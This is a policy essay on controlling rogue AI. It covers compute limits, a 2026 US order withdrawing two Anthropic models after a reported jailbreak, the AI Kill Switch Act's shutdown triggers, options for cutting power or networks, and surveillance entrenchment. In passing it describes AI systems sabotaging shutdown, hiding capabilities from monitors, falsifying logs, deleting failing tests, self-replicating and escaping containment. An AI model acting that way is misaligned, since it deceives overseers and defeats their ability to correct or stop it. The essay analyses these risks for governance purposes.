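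The head of the technical body could immediately lower the limit on clusters if waiting would be a security risk. The change would last 30 days unless the treaty's governing council, at first just the United States and China, extended it. The commentary already mentions eight chips as a possible future limit.

### Facilities and populations

Inspecting a few hundred large data centres is industrial regulation. The United States already stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and slaughterhouses may not operate without government inspectors on site. Regulated companies know that the rules apply to them and can pay lawyers to contest a decision, and inspecting their sites does not intrude on anyone's home life. Searching ordinary computers for small AI systems would instead affect the whole population, including people who have never used AI. Someone whose television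 box or laptop came under suspicion might not know that anything was running on it.

Supporters of monitoring have relied on this distinction from the start. According to *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024), the belief that only a few prominent companies could supply enough computing power for dangerous AI made it easier to protect everyone else's privacy. The paper warned that small models trained on widely available computers would weaken that advantage.

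A government can watch nearly everyone while dealing with very few companies. The NSA's phone-records programme needed the cooperation of only a few telephone companies. Cloud customer lists, traffic records and bank reports are also held by a limited number of firms but describe what millions of people do. Whose behaviour the records describe is therefore a better test than how many companies hold them. By that test, chip registries and power readings from data centres belong with industrial regulation, while traffic and payment monitoring belongs with surveillance of the population. Know-your-customer rules could belong with either, depending on the threshold at which they apply.

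In 2024, Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, themselves named the main dangers of monitoring computing. It could expose private activity, because almost every part of modern life involves computing. Collected data could leak to competitors or hostile states. Central control over computing would also give governments and well-connected companies a tool for suppressing dissent. O'Gara and colleagues likewise warn that careless design could give governments a new means of surveillance.

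Sastry and colleagues reply mainly by proposing to exclude small-scale computing and regulate only the chips and data centres behind the largest models. They also recommend privacy-preserving technical methods and legal safeguards. This reply is strong where the danger is a company training a huge model, because the work needs equipment that hardly anyone owns. It is much weaker for a rogue AI that has already escaped. Zhou and Freeman studied replication on television boxes because such a system might not need a data centre.

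Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse parts of their treaty, but argue that the alternative is worse. Without a treaty, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. If that forecast is right, their argument is strong, but it does not show that the treaty's own powers would be safe. One precedent the draft cites is the extensive surveillance the US government already conducts, including of Americans. That precedent shows that such monitoring is possible, but the history of the phone-records programme is a reason for stricter limits.

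The draft is more restrained about ordinary computers than its other provisions might suggest. It doubts that monitoring them would be possible and calls it "certainly not morally desirable". Governments that accept this judgement would have to tolerate some rogue AI on household devices, or find ways to limit its damage without searching for every copy.

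## Government orders to shut AI systems down

The US government has made one company withdraw two AI models worldwide, probably under an export-control law. Neither model had escaped human control. A bill now before Congress would create a shutdown power for systems that do escape, but it would not cover copies running on other people's hardware.

### The order of 12 June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company said the letter required it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the practical effect as a global kill switch. *America Needs an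 Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, after 18 days.

The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Commerce most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the Act's "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Commerce can also send a company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The June letter applied to every foreigner everywhere, a breadth that Just Security calls unprecedented.

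The directive's basis in export-control law is doubtful. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been controlling. The model's weights fit the law best, but customers never receive them, so a rule about weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff. Answers that help someone build a cyberweapon might count as controlled "technology". Use of the model over the internet is the weakest fit, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software remotely. In January the House had passed a bill to extend the controls to some remote use, which suggests its members thought existing law did not go that far. Legion LegalTech, a customer that said the loss of access was eroding its viability, sued on 23 June and argued that no statute could support the directive.

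The two sides also disagree about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work, and Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed a handful of minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models shared. It also said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

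Outsiders have no good way to decide between these accounts. No published standard set how dangerous a jailbreak must be before the government may act, and the order took effect without a hearing. Rasser adds that it is unclear whether any third party had checked the technical claims. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on how its models could be used, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. None of this proves retaliation, since the jailbreak may have been as serious as Sacks said, but written reasons and an independent test would have made suspicions of retaliation much easier to dismiss.

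### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Secretary of Homeland Security emergency powers over AI, exercised through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July.

The bill covers a company if one of its AI systems meets three conditions. Developing the system took computing worth more than $100 million at market prices, the company offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test excludes every new model, because a model released in June has no revenue from the year before. The department might avoid this by treating a company's successive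 models as one technology.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system from running, cut off its users and shut it down. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. Once the Secretary determines that such an incident has occurred, she or he can order the company to act. There are four kinds, and none of them counts if it happens during structured testing:

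- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

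Only the second trigger requires harm. The fourth is very broad, because AI systems often do something other than what people wanted. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The bill gives more alarming examples, such as a system that obtains its own weights without permission, but it does not limit the trigger to them.

The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their agreement. The main restraint is that the action ordered must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. When writing the rules for companies, the department must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and milder steps, such as slowing a system down or disabling one of its abilities.

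One clause requires a company to be able to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that the company or the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, or of "a violation of law or the terms of service". Normally the company only has to have this ability, but after a covered incident the Secretary may order the company to use it. The text does not require the suspended users to have had any part in the incident. Terms of service are private contracts that often forbid lawful conduct, so a government order could rest on a rule that no legislature passed. It could also cover users who have not broken the rule but pose a risk of doing so. The company must tell suspended users about the order where practicable, but the bill gives them no appeal.

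The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not decide within five days, the request counts as denied. The company can also appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The court could presumably pause the order under its general powers, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling and no standard for how much the judges should defer to the Secretary. Defying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day. The bill requires notice and a chance for a hearing before a fine, but it requires neither before a shutdown.

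Nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from federal, state and local disclosure laws. The exemption would protect trade secrets and details that hackers could use, but it would also make it hard for outsiders to check whether an incident happened as the Secretary described it. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but would have no deadline for doing so and no duty to publish the report.

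The department would also decide who the law covers in future. The Secretary must update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, considering the burden on small businesses, national security and anything else the Secretary finds relevant. The $100 million and $500 million thresholds could therefore change, although the bill itself exempts those who run or offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

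The text sets no end date for a shutdown order or for the power to issue one. A shutdown could continue after the company had fixed the cause, unless the Secretary or a court lifted it. Congress was more careful in a 2015 law to protect the electricity grid, under which the Energy Secretary's emergency orders expire after 15 days unless the Secretary renews them.

At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If Congress doesn't, he would have to reintroduce it in January, but he would then be chair of the House Democratic caucus, the fourth-highest post in the new majority.

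### The arguments over the bill

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) points out that no law currently requires developers of the most powerful models to be able to intervene when a system misbehaves. It argues that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June because it lacked proper authority. It also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, though those voters may not want the Secretary of Homeland Security to control it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports the bill, compares it to brakes, which let people drive fast.

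If a government is going to shut models down, a statute is better than a secret letter. Compared with the June order, the Act would name the responsible officials, list the triggers, require proportionate action and give the company a route to court. But it would not replace the export power. Unlike FISA, the Act has no clause making its own procedures exclusive, so an official could avoid its conditions by sending another "is informed" letter.

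The bill probably does not address the problems that the June and July incidents caused, although Lieu's office says it does. The July agents were using an unreleased OpenAI model in an internal test, so their attack on Hugging Face probably falls outside the bill's definitions, though one could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents got out. The sponsors' copy of the bill is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack, which may explain the poor fit. In June, researchers had shown that someone could misuse a model, but nobody had reported any of the four triggers occurring outside a test.

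Security critics object to the kill switch itself. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares it to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the NSA developed in 1993 with built-in government access. Within a year, researchers had found a serious flaw in that access system. The article argues that a mandatory shutdown mechanism would likewise give attackers a target, and that foreign governments would hesitate to run American AI agents that Washington can turn off. It concedes that the analogy is imperfect, because the Clipper Chip exposed private messages while a kill switch threatens a service's availability.

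This objection seems too strong for models that run on the developer's own servers. Anthropic withdrew two models within hours in June, so the ability to turn them off already existed, and the bill does not give officials direct access to it. The objection would be much stronger if the rules required companies to keep remote control over software installed at customers such as banks or power stations. Even for hosted models, a mistaken order does more harm as reliance on AI agents grows, because hospitals and water companies could lose a service they depend on before they can object.

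CyberScoop also objects that revenue and computing costs are poor measures of how dangerous an agent is, and that the cybersecurity agency would have far too much discretion. Lawyers and policy analysts who worry about due process have similar concerns. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use shutdown switches, what they would turn off and when this would be justified. H.R. 9917 specifies who decides, but its broad triggers leave it largely unclear when a shutdown would be justified.

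Rasser, writing about the June order, wants the burden of proof to stay with the government throughout. A restriction would continue only with an independently validated finding and a written decision, and an order would lapse if officials missed their deadlines. Under H.R. 9917, by contrast, an official who misses the five-day deadline wins by default.

Few of these critics think the government should have no power. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days before the June letter that the government should be able to block a model if a third-party assessment finds unacceptable risks, though he also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He and the administration therefore agreed that a dangerous model might have to be withdrawn, but differed over who should judge the danger and by what procedure.

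### Copies the developer cannot switch off

In August, Lieu urged passage of the bill this year and said that advanced "closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). A shutdown order suits these models best because their developers keep the weights to themselves and usually run the models. Axios reports that OpenAI has been working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" since the July incident.

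An order to the developer achieves much less once a copy of the system is running on someone else's hardware. The developer may want to comply but have nothing running on its own machines to turn off. The owner of the other hardware is probably not a covered company, because it has earned far less than $500 million from the model.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical developer that licenses a model to a medium-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data-centre space. The resulting agent gains unauthorised access to hospital and utility systems while sending the firm false logs. The developer has no control over the adapted model or the machines it runs on. An order under H.R. 9917 would have little effect, because the developer could not carry it out and the firm would probably be too small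 to be covered.

Somebody would then have to approach the owners of the building, cables or power lines. Colgan and colleagues rank the possible responses on a six-step ladder, from most to least precise. The first two columns below follow their ladder, and the third is an inference about who else would be affected.

| Response | Who would act | Who else might lose service |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | Developer or the firm using it | Nobody |
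| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | People relying on the same accounts |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | All of the model's users |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | Other customers in the building |
| 5. Compel network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges, data-centre operators | Anyone sharing those connections |
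| 6. Cut off grid power | Electricity company, grid operator, government | Possibly homes and businesses nearby |

H.R. 9917 mostly concerns the first three steps. Each later step affects more people unconnected to the AI system and requires an order to a company that did not build it.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could currently cut the electricity to an escaped AI system both quickly and lawfully. If private companies refuse to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts, which takes time. Backup generators and batteries can also keep a data centre running when its grid connection fails, as on-site power did in two recent events. Running a model needs much less computing than training one, so officials would have more sites to search, and those sites would be harder to notice. Cutting the power is unlikely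 to work against a system that can restart elsewhere faster than officials can find it.

Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglecting how anyone would do it, but they do not propose a new power. A government that takes this criticism seriously will probably want authority over data centres, carriers and electricity companies in advance, and it might look for that authority in old laws. Since 1942, for example, the Communications Act has let a US president who proclaims a war or a threat of war close facilities for wire communication. No president has used that provision on the internet, and using it against an AI system with no known country behind it would stretch the meaning of "threat of war" considerably.

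Britain has considered a broader power over data centres, mainly because of concerns about hacking and outages. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in the House of Commons in November 2025, would regulate data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if they serve only their owner's business. As introduced, it would also let a minister give directions to regulated companies when a threat to their systems endangers national security and the direction is necessary and proportionate. A minister might try to use such a direction to make an operator disconnect a rogue AI, so Parliament could create a shutdown power without debating AI.

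The harm to civil liberties depends heavily on how narrowly officials can aim these powers. A judge's order to disconnect one identified server is similar to an ordinary search warrant. A general power to disconnect networks is much more dangerous. In January 2011, during mass protests, the Egyptian government cut off almost the whole country's internet for about five days, mostly by instructing a small number of providers. An American government would face stronger courts, but its order would also go to a few companies, and people who lost their connection would find it harder to organise against the shutdown.

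### Global measures and the problem of attribution

Shutting down one facility would achieve little if copies of an AI system had spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, considers three measures that the United States might in theory take alone and at short notice. It assumes an extreme case in which a rogue AI threatens the government's survival and human well-being on a large scale.

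- Electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions would have a very uncertain effect on well-shielded computers. They could wreck power systems that people need, and other nuclear states might take them for an attack and retaliate.
- A global internet shutdown could slow the spread of the AI and stop its copies from coordinating. It would also disrupt finance, public safety and industry. It would probably be incomplete, because the internet has so many alternative routes, and people would still have to remove the AI afterwards without using the internet themselves.
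- Specialised AI tools could spread from computer to computer, either deleting the rogue system or using up the computing power it needs. This is more targeted but speculative, and people might lose control of the tools as well.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that prevention and planning before a crisis matter more. The first two are far too destructive for routine suppression. The third might appeal to a government that wanted to keep rogue AI scarce for years, because most people would hardly notice it. But it would put government software on private computers without their owners' consent, and the software would have to inspect each machine to find its target. There is a limited precedent from April 2021, when a federal court let the FBI delete malicious code from hundreds of privately owned email servers in the United States, in many cases before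 the owners knew. The FBI had a warrant and a list of machines known to be infected, but a self-spreading tool might not have either.

Before choosing a response, a government would also need to know what it was fighting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025 with different groups, including current and former officials. The participants played the president's most senior security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first they did not know who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

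The advice depended heavily on whom participants blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they treated it as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese action, perhaps around Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both, but some measures made sense either way, such as better defending critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

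The exercise is best read as evidence of what experienced officials feel they lack. They thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down machines such as robots and connected vehicles, and they asked for faster ways to trace an attack and a detailed plan prepared in advance. In two of the runs, participants discussed building shutdown switches into many kinds of networked product and raised concerns about security and civil rights. Four runs of a game cannot show what a real government would do, however, and the designers chose a scenario in which AI agents turned out to be the culprits.

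Some of these requests, such as better defences and faster analysis of attacks, need not restrict anyone's liberty. Shutdown switches are different because manufacturers would have to install them in everyday products before any emergency. Even if the law allowed officials to use them only in a crisis, the means of turning off people's machines would always be there.

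## Would suppression of rogue AI entrench its powers?

Entrenchment is the condition of a power that has become hard to remove even when its justification has weakened. The history of counterterrorism gives some reason to expect it of the powers a government would use to keep rogue AI scarce. The argument has five premises:

1. No recognisable end: nobody could establish that the last rogue AI was gone.
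2. Lasting access: suppression needs continuing access to general-purpose chips and networks, which people also use for everything else.
3. Cheap reuse: officials can turn that access to other purposes at little extra cost.
4. Secret judgement: the agencies that hold the access would also judge, largely in secret, whether they still need it.
5. Past record: under such conditions, counterterrorism powers lasted and spread.

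If all five premises hold, the powers used against rogue AI would probably last and spread too. This is a prediction from past cases, so it could be wrong even if every premise is true, and it doesn't settle whether suppression would be worth the harm. If each premise is 80% likely and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is only about 33% (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). They are probably not independent, though, because a threat that hides well is both hard to declare over and hard to suppress without wide access. The premises also hold to different degrees for different powers, so a weak premise may lower the risk of entrenchment without removing it.

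### Counting copies

Defenders might be able to count rogue AI much better than police can count terrorist plotters, and a good count could show when the threat was over. A plot may exist only in a few people's heads until shortly before the attack, whereas a running AI system uses electricity, memory and usually a network connection. Copies of the same model are also identical files. Public health workers managed such a count with smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared eradicated in 1980. They could search for it because nearly every patient had a visible rash and no animal carried the virus.

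Rogue AI has no visible sign, like a rash, that would help inspectors find it. A model stored on a disconnected drive does nothing an inspector could detect, and a small change to its weights changes the file's digital fingerprint. Rogue agents may not stand out by their behaviour either, because they could be operating among a very large number of agents, almost all of them doing what someone asked. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reports an upper estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models.

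Sampling has limits as well. Suppose ten billion devices could each run a small rogue model, and inspectors check a random million of them and find nothing. They can then be 95% confident that no more than about three devices in a million have a copy, but that still allows for about 30,000 copies. To have a 95% chance of finding a single surviving copy, they would have to check 95% of the devices. Sampling only volunteers would avoid compulsory searches, but people who neglect their devices would probably be less likely to volunteer.

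A count of rogue AIs would still be valuable because it could show the public whether the problem was getting better or worse, which counterterrorism agencies have rarely been able to do. It could also support a decision to relax some powers once few rogue AIs remained. But someone would have to choose the threshold and accept the blame if the remaining AIs multiplied, so a count alone would not be enough to end the powers.

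### Few chips and fewer makers

Suppression might not need access to ordinary people's machines if rogue AI could run only on advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues explain that these chips are easier to control than data, algorithms and finished models, which anyone can copy, because a chip is a physical object that a seller can refuse to hand over. For some steps in making these chips, there is also only one company in the world, whereas each sensitive good that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers.

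Sastry and colleagues compare chips with uranium. Inspectors have kept accounts of uranium for decades, from the mine to the enrichment plant, and nobody has carried out an act of nuclear terrorism. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge limits to the comparison. Radiation helps customs officers find nuclear material at a border, but chips give off none. Knowing how a bomb works is also of little use without uranium, while someone with a model's weights can skip the huge computation that produced them and needs only enough chips to run the model.

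Advanced chips are a small share of all chips, but there are still many of them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that one supplier, Broadcom, shipped roughly 800,000 AI chips in the third quarter of 2026. Stewart also cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. A registry could still track most large data centres, but officials who took the threat seriously would want a way to look for the missing chips.

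### A threshold that keeps falling

The number of chips a dangerous system needs will probably change. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard AI test has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate uses five tests in mathematics, science and games of skill.

Suppose a rogue system needs 1,690 chips today. If hardware needs fell as fast as cost, an equally capable system would need 1,690/13 = 130 chips after one year and 130/13 = 10 after two. More generally, if needs fall by a factor of k each year, the system needs 1,690/kᵗ chips after t years.

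Hardware needs may fall much more slowly than cost, for several reasons:

- Prices also fall when competition cuts profit margins or when hardware gets cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year. They then looked only at open models, which anyone can run and which should therefore carry small markups, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. About a threefold yearly gain remained, which they attribute to better algorithms.
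- A provider can spread the cost of its chips over many users at once. A single copy still needs enough memory to hold the whole model, however few questions it answers.
- Models below a certain size may never make good agents. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* raises this possibility. It adds that small models trained to imitate large ones seem more brittle, and that benchmarks may flatter them.
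- The fall slows down. According to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the cost of a given performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold two years later.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower fall in prices. List prices per token (a short piece of text), adjusted for model quality, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and the data did not establish any fall in the price per completed task. Zhu measures the whole market, while Roodman tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score, and Zhu says Roodman's figure cannot be tested with the per-task data. Roodman's measure is more relevant here because a rogue system, or someone running it, does not need a typical commercial model.

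The table applies the three rates to the same system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would require any cluster of more than sixteen chips to be in a declared facility.

| Yearly fall in chips needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | Time until fewer than 100 | Time until fewer than 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 130 | 10 | 13 months | 22 months |
| Threefold | 563 | 188 | 2.6 years | 4.2 years |
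| 40% | 1,014 | 608 | 5.5 years | 9.1 years |

Any rule limited to large facilities faces the same problem at all three rates, and the rate only affects how soon. If the limit stays the same, systems as dangerous as the original eventually run on hardware the rule does not cover. If the government lowers the limit to keep up, the rule reaches universities and medium-sized companies, then small offices, and finally people with a powerful computer at home. Officials could present each reduction as maintaining the existing protection, even though it would put new people under inspection. Technical progress would be enough to keep expanding the rule, whereas the ratchet in emergency law needs a new crisis for every expansion.

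For a regulator who counts chips, the threefold estimate may even be too low, because it leaves out gains from better hardware, and a newer chip can do the work of several older ones. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trail the strongest models by a year or less on several benchmarks. The same trend also allows more copies to run, because a data centre that could run one such system today could run 169 once each needed only ten chips.

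Sastry and colleagues expect this erosion but still recommend leaving small-scale computing alone. They argue that society should use the time gained from controls on large facilities to develop defences. This is a good argument for a fixed limit. A system that runs on ten chips two years from now will face defenders with much better AI than today's, so it may be no more dangerous than ordinary malware. But the limit would stay fixed only if legislators still accepted this argument after an escaped system on ten unregulated chips had done serious damage.

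### Reuse and the rights of software

How easily officials could reuse their access for other purposes depends on what information it gives them. A list of which companies own which data-centre chips will not help anyone find a protester, but records of which computers contact which services can, and an agency that already has those records can run another search with almost no effort. Immigration officers now use airport security data to find travellers, which shows how little work it takes to put data to a new use.

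AI makes large collections of records easier to search. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems for surveillance, policing and similar purposes, from number-plate readers in the United States to a policing platform in China. They found many of the same features enabling authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, including the use of administrative data for law enforcement and human oversight that failed because users ignored the rules. They had expected these features to differ greatly between political systems. Because they picked systems already suited to surveillance or control, the comparison cannot show how often systems built for other purposes come to enable authoritarian practices.

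A defender of suppression can point out that software has no civil rights and that deleting a rogue program does not wrongly imprison anyone. Even *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026), which proposes that policymakers treat some AI systems as actors alongside people, states and companies, does not claim that these systems are persons. Police would also have no suspect community to infiltrate, such as the congregation of a mosque. The burden of the search would fall on everyone, which would give the majority a reason to end it. Pandemic restrictions ended partly for that reason.

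The threat to liberty comes from the search for a rogue program rather than its deletion, because officials have to look for it on machines that belong to people and hold their letters and photographs. Suspicion could also settle on particular groups, such as people who run open models at home, use anonymous browsers or do research on AI. The June 2026 order against Anthropic singled out foreign nationals. Few people would notice an automatic scan of their internet traffic, whereas everyone noticed the lockdowns, so the majority might be monitored without ever objecting.

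A program's lack of rights also removes the safeguard of lawsuits. People whom the state wrongly suspects of terrorism can sometimes sue, and their cases have exposed several abuses in counterterrorism. The program's owner may never learn that anyone inspected the machine.

### Who would judge the threat

Outsiders can study AI more easily than they can study terrorists. Anyone with suitable hardware can test whether a public model can copy itself, and companies and independent researchers have published such tests. Nobody can run a comparable experiment on al-Qaeda. A legislature could therefore get good evidence about what AI systems can do without relying on the agency that wants the power.

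That evidence would not show how many rogue systems were running or how many the agency had stopped. Only the agency and a few companies would know, and they would have a legitimate reason to keep it secret, since publishing a detection method helps people (and perhaps AI systems) evade it. The government did not publish its June order, and the AI Kill Switch Act would exempt much of what companies report from disclosure laws. But much of this secrecy would be a choice, because an agency can publish how many copies it found without explaining how it found them. The premise about secret judgement is therefore easier to make false than the premise about an end.

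### One family of cases

Counterterrorism after 2001 is a narrow basis for predicting how governments will treat a different threat. The American, British and French laws were responses to similar attacks by related groups, and governments borrowed ideas from one another, so the laws are not independent cases. Scholars also pay more attention to emergency powers that last than to those that lapse.

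A 1970 law requires American banks to report large cash transactions, originally to help the government find tax evaders and organised criminals. After September 2001 Congress extended the system to terrorism. The $10,000 threshold, set in the early 1970s, had not changed by 2025, but inflation had cut its value to less than a seventh of the original. The rule therefore covered many more ordinary transactions, though nobody had voted to widen it. A fixed limit on chips would have the opposite effect, because dangerous AI systems would escape it as they came to need less computing power. But a rule covering any hardware able to run a system of a certain capability would widen automatically, as the bank rule did.

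The prediction rests on agencies' incentives as well as on a count of cases. Whatever the threat, an agency would fear being blamed for a missed disaster and would lose little by keeping a power it did not use.

Two cases that turned out differently help show which premises matter. Most pandemic powers ended, and the pandemic was tracked in daily figures and imposed burdens that everyone felt. Uranium accounting has lasted for decades but has not become a way to watch the population, because a ledger of nuclear material reveals very little about anyone's private life. These cases suggest that powers last when the threat has no clear end, and spread when they are easy to reuse for other purposes. Two cases cannot prove this, but if it is right, a permanent power need not spread.

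### A sealed chip and an office that reads traffic

Sastry and colleagues describe possible future technology that would let a regulator learn little more than whether a sealed chip is running a program on an approved list, if engineers can make it work securely. In the simplest case, an inspector would query the chip and receive only a yes or no, without any user's name, data or output.

An office that read all internet traffic to find AI agents would also need companies to hand over their encryption keys, or software on people's own devices, because most traffic is encrypted. Like the inspector, the office would expect to keep looking for rogue AI indefinitely.

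| Premise | Inspector of sealed chips | Office that reads traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No recognisable end | Holds | Holds |
| Lasting access | Holds for sealed chips only | Holds for everyone who goes online |
| Cheap reuse | Mostly fails for watching people, but could hold for controlling what they run | Holds |
| Secret judgement | Need not hold, since the inspector can publish the totals | Holds, since only the office knows what it read |
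| Past record | Closer to uranium accounting | Closer to the NSA's phone-records programme |

One question a day would give the inspector 365 bits a year, about as much information as 46 letters of text. No official could reconstruct a person's friendships or opinions from that. The office, by contrast, would collect information about both on its first day, and officials could use it for a new purpose just by running a new search.

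Although the inspector reports only yes or no, it could still enforce censorship, because somebody has to write the list of approved programs. A government could leave out a messaging program whose messages it cannot read, or a chatbot that criticises it. This would be function creep through what the list excludes rather than through how the data is used. If the list were public, people would notice this more easily than a secret search, but they might still be unable to run the excluded program.

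Chip inspections might also fail to find rogue AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were models that OpenAI had chosen to run, so the chips they ran on might well have passed inspection. A rogue system on an old graphics card or a television box would be using hardware that nobody had sealed. As systems need fewer chips, more of the danger moves to machines that inspectors cannot check. The less intrusive method would then catch less and less, and officials would have a growing reason to ask for more intrusive powers.

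### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Pervasive surveillance could still be worth having even if all of this were true. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial inventions, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that made it.

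Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery. His argument for surveillance goes roughly as follows:

1. Some technology may let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction with materials that are available everywhere.
2. Among billions of people, a few would use it even if they were certain to be caught and punished.
3. Deterrence does not stop such people, and secrecy about the technology would sooner or later fail.
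4. Only a state that can detect and stop nearly every attempt would then prevent devastation.
5. That requires something close to continuous monitoring of everyone.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He describes a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings, and officers review whatever seems suspicious. He calls the protection it would offer a considerable reason in favour, and says the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that his vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He does not endorse the system, and leaves the overall verdict open.

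He also accepts that such a system could help despots survive or let an intolerant majority impose its beliefs, and that building it creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism" even if nobody intends to use it that way. This is the most serious objection to his argument. A despotic government that could observe every conversation might never face a successful revolt, so building the system could be a permanent mistake.

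A simple inequality shows what the two sides need to estimate. Let p be the probability that such a technology appears, r the share of the risk that surveillance removes, and D the loss from devastation. Let q be the increase in the probability of lasting despotism, T the loss from that, and C the everyday cost in money and freedom. Surveillance is then worth its price only if

p × r × D > q × T + C.

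Suppose p is 5% and r is one half. If devastation and lasting despotism are equally bad and C is negligible, surveillance is worthwhile as long as it raises the probability of despotism by less than 2.5 percentage points. If despotism is five times as bad because it lasts for centuries, the limit falls to half a percentage point. Nobody has a good estimate of any of these numbers, and a small change in q can change whether surveillance is worthwhile.

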